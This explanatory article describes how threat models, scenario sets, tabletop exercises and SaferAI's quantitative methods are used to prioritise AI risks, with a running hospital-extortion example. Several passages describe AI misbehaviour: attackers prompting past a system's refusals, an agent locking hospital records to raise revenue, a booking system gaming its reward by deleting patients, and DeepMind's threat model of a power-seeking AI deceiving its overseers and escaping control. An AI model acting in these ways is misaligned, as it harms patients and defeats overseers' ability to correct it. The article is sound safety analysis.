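# Threat models and scenario exercises as tools for setting priorities among AI risks

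## What threat models, scenarios and forecasts are

Threat models, written scenarios and crisis exercises are methods for working out how a technology could cause harm before it does. Funders, researchers and regulators use them in AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, to decide which dangers to work on first, because nobody has the money or staff to work on all of them at once. The many possible dangers include criminals using AI systems to break into computers, terrorists using them to plan a biological attack, a government using them to entrench itself, and the systems themselves acting against the wishes of the people who run them.

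Road safety officials can start by counting crashes, but there are very few events to count for the most severe AI risks. Forecasters normally begin from a base rate, the frequency of an outcome among similar past events. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, points out that nobody can compute one for humanity's transition to far more powerful AI, because no such transition has happened before. Some records exist where AI worsens an old problem such as fraud, but *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) warns that data on the situation without AI is often missing too. The paper adds that developers fit a modern AI system to data instead of designing it part by part, so they have no blueprint from which to work out how it might fail.

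### Risk as three questions

Nuclear engineers had a similar shortage of accidents to learn from, and a widely used definition of risk came out of their arguments. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduce a risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? Each possible event gets a row in a table, with a scenario *s*, a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*. The risk is the whole table:

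R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick object to the common shortcut of multiplying probability by damage, because very different risks can have the same product. Suppose a hospital has a one in ten chance each year of losing $1 million, and a one in ten thousand chance of losing $1 billion. Both come to $100,000 a year, but the hospital could probably pay the $1 million out of reserves, whereas losing $1 billion would close it.

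Kaplan and Garrick also separate hazard from risk. A hazard is a source of possible harm, and harm is the damage people suffer. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it is a great risk in a rowboat but a small one in the liner *Queen Elizabeth*. Safeguards reduce the risk, and Kaplan and Garrick count awareness among them, because a driver who knows about a hole in the road around the corner is safer than one who doesn't. This is a modest argument for threat modelling, even where nobody can quantify the result.

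Kaplan and Garrick use "probability" to mean a degree of confidence, so a person can assign one to an event that has never happened. They distinguish probability from frequency, which is the result of repeated trials, but use frequency to calibrate it. Giving any event a probability of 0.632 means being as confident in it as you would be of drawing number 632 or lower from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. On this view, a lack of data is a reason to use probability, not to refuse to use it, because probability is the tool for handling a lack of data.

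This makes it legitimate to put numbers on unprecedented events, but the numbers may still be bad. Kaplan and Garrick hold that two rational observers with the same evidence must reach the same figures. Disagreement about AI casts doubt on that claim. Convergence Analysis describes a forecasting tournament in which subject experts and skilled general forecasters argued for months about the chance that AI causes human extinction, and ended about as far apart as they began. Kaplan and Garrick could reply that the two groups never shared all their background knowledge, but that is true of every real dispute.

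Critics of an official American study of reactor safety objected that any list of scenarios is incomplete and may omit the dangerous one. Kaplan and Garrick agree, and add a row N + 1 for everything that nobody has thought of. Analysts then estimate its probability like any other, and can always use the evidence that nothing in that row has happened yet. This evidence is more useful the longer the record, so it helps somewhat after decades of reactor operation but hardly at all for an AI system released last month.

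### The tools, applied to one hospital

In a hypothetical case, a criminal gang uses an AI system to extort money from a hospital. The hazard is the system's ability to write persuasive emails and find weaknesses in software. The harms are cancelled operations, a ransom payment, private records published online, and perhaps the death of a patient while being taken by ambulance to a more distant hospital.

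A **risk pathway** is the chain of events from the hazard to the harm. Here, the gang uses prompts to get past the AI system's refusals and has it write an email that looks like a supplier's invoice. A billing clerk types her password into a fake page. The gang moves from the billing system to the patient records, copies them and locks the originals. The hospital tries to use its backups, but they are on the same network and have been locked too. Touzet and colleagues say a well-formed scenario should also mark the barriers along the pathway, where a safeguard may hold or fail. This one has at least three: the system's refusals, the clerk's suspicion and the backups.

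A **threat model** adds who or what could cause the harm, and under what conditions. In the hospital example, the gang has five members, some money, plenty of patience and no expert programmer, and the hospital asks its staff only for a password. A gang with an expert programmer would need the AI system much less, so improving the system's refusals would do much less to protect the hospital. Analysts often draw such a model as a fault tree or other diagram. They can use it to show that a route to harm exists and where someone could block it, but they can't yet say whether anyone is likely to take it.

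A **risk model** is a threat model with estimates of likelihood and severity for its steps. Suppose that without AI, extortion gangs attack ten hospitals a year in some region, get in one time in ten, and find the backups exposed in half of those cases. The baseline risk, meaning the risk without AI, is then 10 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5 successful extortions a year. If AI writes phishing emails so quickly that the gangs can attack forty hospitals a year with the same rate of success, the total rises to 2. The uplift, or increase over the baseline, is 1.5. If each successful extortion costs $5 million, AI adds $7.5 million a year in losses.

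All these figures are made up, and in a real model many of them would be somebody's judgement, but they are still useful for choosing a remedy. If hospitals move their backups off the network, and the share of exposed backups drops from a half to a tenth, the total with AI falls to 0.4 a year, which is lower than before the gangs had AI. Analysts who stop at a qualitative assessment generally end with adjectives, as Paté-Cornell (2025) observes in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, and adjectives like "small" and "moderate" can't be multiplied to get such a result. The calculation does not include the AI system's score on a test of hacking skill. Touzet and colleagues treat such scores as inputs to a risk model. A funder who ranks dangers by test scores is ranking hazards, and may badly misjudge how much harm each would cause.

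The remaining tools are less precise but broader or more detailed. A **scenario set** is a group of plausible futures that people test their plans against, usually without assigning probabilities. One common method, which Convergence Analysis describes, takes two uncertain questions with two possible answers each and combines the answers to get four futures. The hospital's managers might ask whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and whether the law allows ransom payments. Offline backups look sensible in all four futures, but a contract with a ransom negotiator is worth having only in the two where payment is legal.

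A **scenario forecast** is one detailed, dated story that its authors offer as close to their best guess. In one such story, a gang gains access to a new AI system in February 2027 and has attacked eleven clinics by May. A regional hospital pays a $4 million ransom in June, which attracts imitators, and the legislature bans ransom payments in September. *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid AI progress, has this form. Readers can check the dated story against events and see how one event could set off the next. However, long stories almost never come true as written. If a story has ten developments, and each is 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all ten occur is about 35%.

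A **tabletop exercise** is a facilitated session in which people play decision-makers in an unfolding situation. For example, the facilitator might tell a hospital director, a police officer, an insurer and a health official that the hospital's records system went down at six that morning. The players may then find that nobody knows who has the authority to divert ambulances, a gap that an analyst of phishing emails would probably never have found. RAND, an American policy research organisation, runs tabletop exercises on AI crises. In another exercise, *Intelligence Rising*, players act as governments and technology companies racing to build radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, almost 200 hours of play.

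### Which questions each tool can settle

Set against Kaplan and Garrick's questions, every tool except the risk model has at least one large gap.

| Tool | What can happen? | How likely is it? | How bad would it be? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | One route, step by step | Open | The kind of harm, seldom its size |
| Risk model | The route in the underlying threat model | An estimate, ideally with a range | An estimate |
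| Scenario set | Several contrasting futures | Usually open, on purpose | A description for each future |
| Scenario forecast | One dated sequence | The authors' best guess, often without a number for each step | A description |
| Tabletop exercise | How people respond, and where plans break | Open | Largely up to the facilitator |

The likelihood column is the easiest to misread. A vivid story feels probable, and a set of four scenarios can give the impression that each has a one in four chance. Repeating an exercise doesn't establish likelihood either. If players start a race in most of 43 games, that is evidence about how such players behave under the designers' rules, and applying it to real governments would take a separate argument.

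A complete row still doesn't show whether a risk should be a priority. Kaplan and Garrick argue that nobody can call a risk acceptable or unacceptable in isolation, because the answer depends on the costs and benefits of the alternatives. If a safer design costs more, they suggest that the extra money might reduce risk much more if spent on automobile safety or clean drinking water. Similarly, even if a gang could extort the hospital and probably will, a charity's next million dollars might be better spent elsewhere if insurers are already paying for the backups.

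### Two meanings of "threat model"

In computer security, a threat model describes the capabilities that designers assume an attacker can use against a resource. A participant in the mailing-list thread *Possible new IAB program on Internet trust model evolution* quotes this definition from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the Internet's technical standards. Arkko recounts the Task Force's 2003 threat model, under which designers should assume that the attacker controls nearly all of the channel between two computers but that the computers themselves have not been compromised.

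That second assumption is often false, and the people who made it knew that. They made it to limit the scope of the problem. According to *SSL and TLS*, a text on Internet security protocols, designers who won't rule out any attack typically get stuck trying to counter all of them. The hospital's security staff might likewise plan for an attacker who can email any employee but not for a bribed system administrator, without predicting that administrators are honest.

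AI safety researchers use the term more loosely. Dougherty and Pfau's *Threat Models (AI)* describes a threat model as a story of how a particular risk plays out. The story doesn't need an attacker. Suppose a company deploys an AI agent to raise revenue, and the agent works out that it can do so by locking a hospital's records and demanding payment. The hospital would suffer the same harm as it would from the gang, even though nobody intended it.

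Shah's *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment* divides a threat model into a development model, which explains how people come to build a powerful AI system, and a risk model, which explains how that system then leads to catastrophe. Shah argues that researchers need both. The old picture of an AI system that single-mindedly maximises some quantity includes a clear path to disaster, since the system would seek power and resources, but it doesn't explain how anyone would build such a system, so nobody can say how likely the scenario is. Systems trained on large amounts of text have a plausible route to being built, but without an account of how they cause harm, researchers can't tell which remedies to try. Shah's own candidate is a neural network that learns general skills from varied tasks and, when the world changes, as in a pandemic, keeps acting competently without doing what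 people want. Even so, he concludes that the field lacks compelling examples of either kind of model.

Safety researchers at the AI company DeepMind made the same division in 2022. *Clarifying AI X-risk* identifies the threat model they considered the most likely explanation if misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its designers did not intend) did cause an existential catastrophe. In this model, scaling up the methods already in use produces a system that seeks power and deceives its overseers, while important people fail to grasp the warning signs. The researchers stated that their choice was independent of how probable such a catastrophe is. The writer of a later comment on the post still endorsed the threat model but remained unsure how likely its deception step was in systems built on large language models.

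Writers use these terms inconsistently. Shah's "risk model" includes no numbers, whereas Touzet and colleagues include estimates of likelihood and severity in risk modelling and treat threat modelling as the branch of it that usually deals with a deliberate adversary. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI avoids "threat modelling" because, according to its drafters' glossary in *AI Act Documents*, the term already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. Convergence Analysis notes that people also call threat models "hazards" or "failure modes", which confuses the source of a harm with the path to it.

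### Where the tools came from

Scenario work developed around nuclear war, another danger without precedent. Herman Kahn joined RAND, then the research arm of the US Air Force, in 1947. According to Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn*, the nuclear age called for theory over experience because nobody had fought the kind of war that planners expected. The word "scenario" came from Leo Rosten, a humourist and screenwriter who also worked for RAND. He suggested it to his colleagues from film, where it was a slightly dated Hollywood term for the outline of a proposed picture, according to Mechanical Dolphin's *Scenarios, cinema, and the horizon of dreams* (2024). Military wargames are older, but by the 1960s analysts were also using them for nuclear catastrophes.

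Businesses took up scenarios largely because of Shell. The oil company's planners, Pierre Wack among them, were already working with several possible futures before the 1973 oil crisis, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues credit the method with helping Shell do significantly better than its competitors afterwards. The story made scenario planning famous, but it is weak evidence that the method works, because it concerns one company in one crisis, Wack's own articles did much to spread it, and firms whose scenarios missed the crisis had little reason to write about them.

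Threat modelling in software developed separately. *Some Early Writing on Threat Modeling*, by Shostack, traces one well-known early attempt to a 1994 textbook that set out attacks as branching trees. On 1 April 1999 two Microsoft engineers, Kohnfelder and Garg, circulated *The Threats To Our Products*, which contained a checklist called STRIDE, whose letters stand for kinds of attack such as spoofing, tampering and denial of service. They wanted every product team to go through it during design. Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling At Microsoft*, reported that the company's methods had been effective at finding security flaws. He was assessing his own company's work, but Microsoft's engineers could at least check their lists against real attacks on their products, whereas people who model an AI catastrophe can't correct themselves that way.

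## How a threat model is built

It is easiest to start a threat model with the final harm, because analysts can't choose the steps until they know which harm the steps lead to. SaferAI, the research group behind the risk-modelling paper by Touzet and colleagues, has completed the whole process for one set of dangers, those from attackers who use AI to break into computers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack.

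### From 560 combinations to nine scenarios

The SaferAI team counted only economic loss, in US dollars. They acknowledge that cyberattacks also cause psychological and physical harm, and can kill people when they hit critical infrastructure. Using a single unit keeps the scenarios comparable, but it gives too little weight to harm that isn't financial. For example, an attack that delays forty operations and costs a hospital $2 million would rank below a $5 million fraud against a bank.

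With the harm fixed, the team made three lists. For attackers they used a five-level scale from RAND, which runs from hobbyists (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). For targets they took the American and British governments' lists of critical infrastructure sectors. For the means of attack, which security specialists call vectors, they started from a 2025 study in which Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 real incidents. Combining every attacker with every target and every vector gives 560 possibilities, by the count of Murray and colleagues in the methodology paper. (The figure fits five levels of attacker, the sixteen sectors on the American list and seven types of attack.)

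Most of the 560 combinations don't deserve a detailed model. Hobbyists, for example, generally can't attack a power grid. The team favoured attacks with a historical record and dropped unrealistic combinations, near-duplicates, and those where they expected AI to give negligible help. They also changed the lists themselves, so the nine scenarios aren't simply a subset of the original 560. They grouped the sectors into four broad types, one of which includes both hospitals and banks, and replaced vectors such as "phishing" with fuller descriptions, since a phishing email is only one step of an attack.

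| Attacker | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Wealthy or data-rich organisations | Deceptive messages and email fraud |
| OC2 | Wealthy or data-rich organisations | Data theft with bought passwords, then extortion |
| OC2 | Wealthy or data-rich organisations | Phishing and password-stealing software |
| OC3 | Wealthy or data-rich organisations | Flooding a service with traffic |
| OC3 | Small company | Ransomware |
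| OC3 | Large company | Ransomware |
| OC4 | Small infrastructure facility | Sabotage of control systems |
| OC4 | Large infrastructure facility | Sabotage of control systems |
| OC5 | Government, defence and communications | Espionage |

The team paired the two ransomware scenarios, and did the same with the two sabotage scenarios, to examine whether AI lets the same attackers take on larger and better-defended victims.

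The selection rules favor attacks with a long record. This makes sense for ransomware, but it works against attacks that only AI makes possible, because they have no record. The methodology paper therefore calls for novel scenarios too, but analysts must decide how much novelty to allow. The team also dropped attacks where they expected AI to add little, so the nine they kept can't be used to estimate how much of all cybercrime AI affects.

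### Steps, bottlenecks and evidence

To write out the steps, the team used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, from reconnaissance to final impact. They kept a tactic only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail. Good grammar in a ransom note, for example, doesn't belong in the model, because it may help a gang but the gang can get paid without it. An attack can't begin without reconnaissance, so they sometimes treated that tactic as certain to succeed and recorded failures there as fewer attempts. This avoided counting the same failure twice.

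This produces a list of steps that each either succeed or fail, and all of them must succeed for the attack to work. Murray and colleagues concede that real attacks are less clear-cut. A gang might copy only half the patient records and still collect a ransom.

Analysts also have to decide how finely to divide the steps. Narrow steps are easier to estimate and to match with tests of AI systems, but each division commits the analyst to a particular way of carrying out the attack and may leave out others. Murray and colleagues add that experts who estimate narrow steps may each be picturing a different attack, so that their combined answers describe no attack that could happen. For state hackers, whose methods are often unknown, the SaferAI team kept to broad steps such as gaining access.

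A bottleneck is a step that the rest of the pathway depends on and that is hard to complete, either because it is expensive or because it is unlikely to succeed. Rodriguez and colleagues count any step that takes at least 10% of the attack's total resources, and measure how much AI reduces its cost. SaferAI puts more weight on likelihood. The two tests can identify different bottlenecks. Suppose a gang spends half its budget on writing malicious software, which always works, and almost nothing on deceptive emails, which work one time in fifty. The software is the bottleneck by cost, and the emails are the bottleneck by likelihood. AI that writes software cheaply would probably attract new gangs, while AI that writes better emails would make existing gangs more successful, and a hospital would prepare differently for each.

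Finally, analysts decide what evidence would show that a step had become easier. They can use benchmark scores, experts' attempts to make a system behave harmfully, trials that compare people working with and without AI, or reports of real incidents. SaferAI chose benchmarks because they are cheap and work for many systems. From about two dozen, it picked Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws.

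Neither benchmark tests whether an AI system can deceive a billing clerk. The team had to infer that ability from hacking skill, a limitation they acknowledge and one that looks serious for the two phishing scenarios. A trial in which staff receive emails written with and without AI would be much better evidence for that step. Benchmarks also quickly become less useful as AI systems improve. Anthropic's AI model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, solved about 20% of Cybench, and by the end of the year its successor Claude 4.5 solved 60%. Once every system solves nearly every task, the score can't show whether a step has become even easier.

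### Fault trees, event trees, bow-ties and STPA

Engineers have several ways to organise the steps once they have them. A fault tree starts with the harm and works backwards to its causes, joining them with AND where all are necessary and OR where any one will do. The hospital extortion makes a small one:

The hospital loses its patient records for a week if **all** of the following happen (AND):

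- The gang gets into the network, in **any** of three ways (OR):
  - an employee gives away a password;
  - the gang buys a password that somebody else stole;
  - the gang exploits a flaw in the hospital's software.
- The gang reaches the records and locks them.
- The hospital can't restore its backups, for **either** of two reasons (OR):
  - the gang has locked them too;
  - nobody tested them, and they don't work.

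The smallest combinations of events that produce the harm are the tree's minimal cut sets. This tree has 3 × 1 × 2 = 6 of them. Teaching staff to recognise fake emails removes at most two, whereas backups that are offline and tested remove all six. An AI system that writes better emails improves only one of the three ways in, and a gang that can already buy passwords cheaply gains little from it. The number of cut sets doesn't measure likelihood, because two of them could account for most real attacks.

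SaferAI adds a third connector, CHOICE. Under OR, the attacker can try every branch in the same attack, while under CHOICE the attacker has time or money for only one. If the three ways in each work 10% of the time, independently, a gang that tries them all gets in 27% of the time, compared with 10% for a gang that must choose one.

The attack tree is computer security's version of the fault tree. Murray and colleagues decided against building full attack trees because they would have had to treat one network as typical of thousands, with little data on any particular design, and ask experts more questions than they could answer. They used MITRE's broad tactics as a compromise.

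An event tree runs forwards from a trigger, such as a clerk typing her password into a fake page, and branches at each safeguard. A second login check may stop the gang. If it doesn't, the security team may notice before the gang reaches the records. If they don't, the backups may work. Depending on which safeguard works, if any, the hospital changes a password, disconnects a few computers, spends two days restoring files or loses its records for a week. The fault tree contains only the last of these outcomes. Analysts therefore often use the two together, with fault trees to explain why each safeguard in the event tree might fail.

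A bow-tie diagram joins the two around one critical event, with causes on the left and consequences on the right. Safeguards on the left are meant to prevent the event, and those on the right to limit the harm, so a company with safeguards only on the left has no plan if prevention fails. Touzet and colleagues sketch a diagram with the loss of human control over a powerful AI agent as the critical event. They place tests for anomalous behaviour and limits on computing power on the left, and an internationally coordinated shutdown on the right.

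System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) can find dangers that arise even when nothing breaks. Analysts draw the system as a set of controllers, the things they control, and the feedback they receive, then look for actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances. Suppose the hospital's technicians can see the intruder but need a medical director's permission to disconnect the network, because the wards depend on it. The director can't see the alerts and reasonably waits for more information, so the gang gets another hour even though everyone has followed the rules. Touzet and colleagues give an AI example in which an automated checker approves a disguised request for dangerous biological instructions and the human override comes too late. STPA suits cases like these, where the danger comes from timing and hand-offs, but analysts must do more work on the list of unsafe actions before anyone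 can estimate how likely they are.

### When the AI system is the source of the threat

In loss-of-control threat models, the actor is an AI system that a company built and deployed itself, so SaferAI's list of outside attackers (hobbyists, gangs and states) does not apply. Murray and colleagues note that there is also no baseline without AI. The risk of an AI agent escaping its operators did not exist before AI agents, so all of it is new. Analysts can still compare the same system with and without a safeguard, but this measures how much the safeguard reduces the risk, not how large the risk is. SaferAI intends its method to cover loss of control but has so far tested it extensively only on cyberattacks.

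Without an attacker's plan to trace, analysts have to explain why the system would do something its designers didn't want. In a 2022 review, DeepMind's safety researchers sorted published threat models by how they answered that question, hoping to help researchers think of projects and choose between them. *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Vika, 2022) collects the review and its companion posts.

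The review used two technical causes. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the first, specification gaming, as the result of a flaw in the designers' instructions that they didn't foresee. For example, a hospital might reward a booking system for short waiting lists, and the system might shorten them by deleting patients from the lists. In the second, goal misgeneralisation, the instructions are correct, but the system learns a different goal that happened to fit its training. A hospital might reward the system for putting urgent patients first, using training data in which nearly all of them came by ambulance. The system may learn to favour patients who come by ambulance, and would then fail to prioritise urgent patients who arrive by taxi during an ambulance strike.

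The reviewers classified failures by the training data. They called a failure specification gaming if any of the feedback in that data rewarded something a competent, well-motivated AI wouldn't have done. They admitted that a single bad example among a huge number would then put a failure in this category, even if the example had no effect on the system.

They paired these causes with two routes to catastrophe. In misaligned power-seeking, a system gathers resources and influence because these are useful for almost any goal. In the other route, harm comes from complicated interactions among many systems that people depend on and can't easily switch off. Five of the threat models combined both technical causes with power-seeking, and the reviewers concluded that alignment researchers agreed more than their debates suggested. They found no threat model in which misgeneralised goals led to catastrophe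 through many interacting systems, though that combination may still be dangerous. The review focused on catastrophes with mainly technical causes, so it mostly left out those that result from people's bad decisions about how to use AI.

The DeepMind researchers favoured a threat model in which a power-seeking system deceives its overseers. One critic thought this model had too many parts. Developers already train systems on human approval, which rewards answers that fool people. The critic argued that this alone could lead to disaster, and that a story with fewer assumptions ought to be more probable. One of the reviewers replied that the story with the fewest assumptions is "doom happens", which is no use to anyone, and that a detail is worth adding if it keeps most of the probability and also gives researchers a way to attack the problem. The reviewer thought deception met both conditions,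 and guessed the odds were roughly 20 to 1 that an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI would involve explicit deception. A deceptive system must in some sense register that its designers would object, so researchers might be able to extract that knowledge. The more important disagreement is about whether there would be any such knowledge to extract, since the critic expected training to produce habits that mislead people without any explicit reasoning about deceiving them.

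Schemes from 2025 tend to sort the routes by features that are easier to observe. The European Union's code of practice lists loss of control as one systemic risk alongside cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Chin's 2025 scheme, as Murray and colleagues summarise it, describes each risk along seven dimensions, including intent, competence and reach, before tracing its steps. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) ask whether harm would come from an AI system doing something well or doing it badly. They warn that the worst cases may combine the two, as when a system plans expertly but misunderstands a safety rule. They also criticise developers' safety policies for concentrating on misuse and particular capabilities such as deception.

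Developers can test for a capability more easily than for a cause, but the right remedy depends on the cause. Better feedback would stop the booking system from deleting patients, but it would not help the system that favours ambulances. That system already had correct feedback and needed more varied training.

### Harms without a chain of steps

A fault tree needs a harm that either happens or doesn't, which makes concentration of power hard to model. Suppose a government replaces its tax inspectors, then its police analysts, then its court clerks with AI systems over fifteen years. Each replacement is legal and saves money. By the end, a president can carry out orders that thousands of officials would once have refused or leaked to the press. The main safeguard, the officials' ability to refuse, has disappeared as a side effect of cutting costs. An analyst looking for the bottleneck won't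 find it in any single year.

The analyst could pick a more specific event, such as a cancelled election, and work backwards from it. The resulting tree would be usable, but it would probably describe the last few months in detail and miss most of the fifteen years. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method applies to diffuse risks like this one, which rely on effects that cascade over time. Their example of such a risk is labour market disruption.

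Wisakanto and colleagues do try to include such harms. Between the steps of a pathway they place "propagation operators", which are labels for the ways a risk spreads or grows. For example, an AI system might diagnose one group of patients slightly less accurately than others. "Accrual" describes how small harms add up as doctors use the system more. "Correlation" describes what happens if other hospitals adopt similar systems and the same patients get the same wrong answer wherever they go. For most steps that pass through society, Wisakanto and colleagues expect assessors to rely on structured expert judgement because measurements are lacking.

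An analyst can use these labels to record a harm that doesn't fit SaferAI's model. But a regulator can't tell from the word "accrual" how fast the harm is growing or when it will become hard to reverse. STPA may suit concentration of power better because it doesn't require a trigger, and Touzet and colleagues consider it well suited to systems that mix people and technology. An analyst could treat courts, voters and officials as controllers of the government, and ask which of them would stop receiving information, or lose the means to act on it, as AI systems took over the government's work.

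### The pathways nobody imagined

An analyst can do all of this carefully and still omit the pathway that matters. Kaplan and Garrick's extra row reserves some probability for unimagined scenarios but doesn't help anyone find them. *Focus on high priority threats(?)*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, explains that people miss threats because they rank the ones that come to mind first, stop searching once they have a few that look important, and never go back to the rest. The post adds that an attack tree records an analysis but doesn't by itself help an analyst find another route.

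SaferAI's 560 combinations are exhaustive only relative to the three lists behind them. The AI agent that locks a hospital's records to raise revenue appears in none of them because it isn't a hobbyist, a gang or a state. Even if someone had added it, it might well have been dropped because of the preference for attacks that have happened before.

Shostack + Friends Blog recommends going through a diagram of the system part by part with a fixed set of questions to find threats, and only then deciding which ones deserve attention. It also proposes testing the methods used to find threats, for example by checking whether a method gives consistent answers.

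Wisakanto and colleagues adapt probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear and aerospace engineers use to study rare failures. Their taxonomy begins with an AI system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its "affordances" (what it can reach and use, such as the internet), and the parts of the world where harm would occur. Each of these four categories divides into finer levels, down to individual hazards. Assessors go through the entries one at a time instead of starting with the dangers they have heard about.

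For each entry, assessors hold everything else about the system constant, imagine that one aspect at its highest plausible level, and ask what harm becomes possible. The framework calls this bottleneck analysis, though the term doesn't refer here to a difficult step in a pathway. If the entry is a hospital AI assistant's email access, for example, they might ask what would happen if the assistant could write to every patient at once. They then look at pairs of aspects, since two abilities that are harmless alone may be dangerous together. They also trace pathways both forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. Any harm they link to the system only when working backwards shows that their forward analysis was incomplete.

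This should find things that a brainstorming session would miss, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A list of 50 aspects has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. For the larger groups, Wisakanto and colleagues instead catalogue threats that people already know or can think up. Murray and colleagues call the resulting choice of scenarios "potentially overwhelming". Assessors therefore have to select again. Under the framework, they do this by their first impression of severity, informed partly by prominent threat models, which may lead them back to familiar dangers. The framework's designers also acknowledge that ready-made categories can anchor people's thinking.

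They deliberately chose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. It is still uncertain whether their method finds more of the right questions. When they published in 2025, the workbook for assessors was an early version in its first user tests, and they deferred studies of how well it covers the possible hazards.

Assessors may uncover risks that somebody already understands but nobody has linked to the system in question, and they may extrapolate to risks they can see in outline. Wisakanto and colleagues say no current method gives complete protection against risks that nobody has noticed or understands. They advise leaving an ample margin for such risks and repeating the assessment as systems change.

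Some safeguards also work against pathways missing from the threat model. Offline backups protect the hospital's records regardless of how the intruder got in or whether it is a gang or an AI agent. This is a reason to spend some of the money on safeguards close to the harm, even when the bottleneck in the threat model is an earlier step. Planners can do this only for harms they have thought to list.

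## Putting numbers on a threat model

Once analysts have listed the steps of an attack, they can turn the list into an estimate of yearly harm by multiplying four factors:

expected harm per year = N × A × P × D

N is the number of attackers, A is the number of attempts each one makes in a year, P is the probability that every step of an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage from a successful attempt. Expected harm is an average over all the ways the year could go, so it may not be close to the harm in any actual year.

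In an invented example, 50 gangs without AI each attack four hospitals a year. To succeed, a gang has to obtain a password (60% likely), reach the patient records (50% likely once it has a password) and find the backups exposed (60% likely once it has reached the records). P is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.18. If a successful attack costs $1 million, the expected harm is:

50 × 4 × 0.18 × $1m = $36m

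AI then brings in ten more gangs and gives every gang time for six attacks a year. It writes such good emails that gangs get a password 95% of the time, which raises P to 0.285. It also helps them find richer hospitals, where a successful attack costs $1.2 million.

60 × 6 × 0.285 × $1.2m = about $123m

Harm rises 3.4-fold, although no single factor rises by even 1.6.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by | Share of the rise |
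|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs (N) | 50 | 60 | 1.20 | 15% |
| Attempts per gang (A) | 4 | 6 | 1.50 | 33% |
| Chance of success (P) | 0.18 | 0.285 | 1.58 | 37% |
| Damage per success (D) | $1m | $1.2m | 1.20 | 15% |

(Because the factors multiply, the last column compares the logarithms of the increases.)

A test of how well the AI system writes emails would inform only the third row, which accounts for a little over a third of the rise. That row can also rise only so far, because gangs that already obtain a password 95% of the time can gain at most another 5 percentage points from better emails. The number of gangs and attacks has no such limit. Long-range estimates therefore depend heavily on N, A and D, which are the factors experts agree on least.

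### How SaferAI fills in the formula

SaferAI's method, published in December 2025, has six stages. Analysts first choose scenarios and divide them into steps, before assigning any numbers. They then estimate the baseline and choose key risk indicators, which are measurements that bear on each factor. Next, experts estimate how the factors change as the indicators rise, and finally a simulation combines their estimates.

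For ransomware attacks on small companies, Murray and colleagues estimate a baseline of 10 gangs, each making 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success per attempt and about $0.8 million in damage per successful attack. The total is about $102 million a year. The chance of success is low because an attempt must get through nine uncertain steps, even though the hardest, running malicious code on the victim's machines, works half the time and most of the others work at least 70% of the time.

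Some of these figures rest on better evidence than others. The damage estimate combines $650,000 for recovery with $165,000 for ransom, assuming that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. Coveware, a security company, puts the average ransom at about $550,000, while CrowdStrike, another security company, puts it at about $2.7 million. The success rates for individual steps are mostly informed judgement, because gangs rarely publicize their failures and victims have reasons to keep quiet.

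The team checked the result against what criminals earn. In the model, a ten-member gang takes $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs, which is plausible if a Russian security professional earns about $30,000. At that rate, the roughly 3,000 people the team thinks work in the trade would take about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted $813 million in ransom payments worldwide in 2024. A check like this would probably catch a tenfold error in the baseline but not a twofold one.

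SaferAI had tried linking benchmarks to risk on a single step. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, told experts that a criminal group without AI has a 25% chance of creating working malware. They then described five puzzles from the hacking benchmark Cybench, in order of difficulty. The fastest human team took 7 minutes to solve the easiest and 5.5 hours to solve the hardest. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that puzzle were the hardest one its AI system could reliably solve. They gave 30–35% for the systems of the time and 40–65% for a system that could solve the whole benchmark.

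These results are weak evidence because only seven experts answered every question, they had 15 minutes per puzzle, and the researchers dropped the answers of two people who had misread the question. Still, the pilot established a format that SaferAI could extend to a whole attack.

In the full study, experts gave four numbers for each factor: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They first answered alone, then discussed their reasons in a workshop run by superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events), and then answered again. This format is called a modified Delphi study. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, not to force agreement.

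The benchmark scores needed a rough conversion, because experts had to imagine an AI system that solves every task up to a certain difficulty, while real systems solve some hard tasks and fail some easy ones. On BountyBench, the collection of real software flaws, the best recorded system had solved five tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. The team added up these ranks to get 113, noted that the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and treated the system as able to solve the fourteen easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of them.

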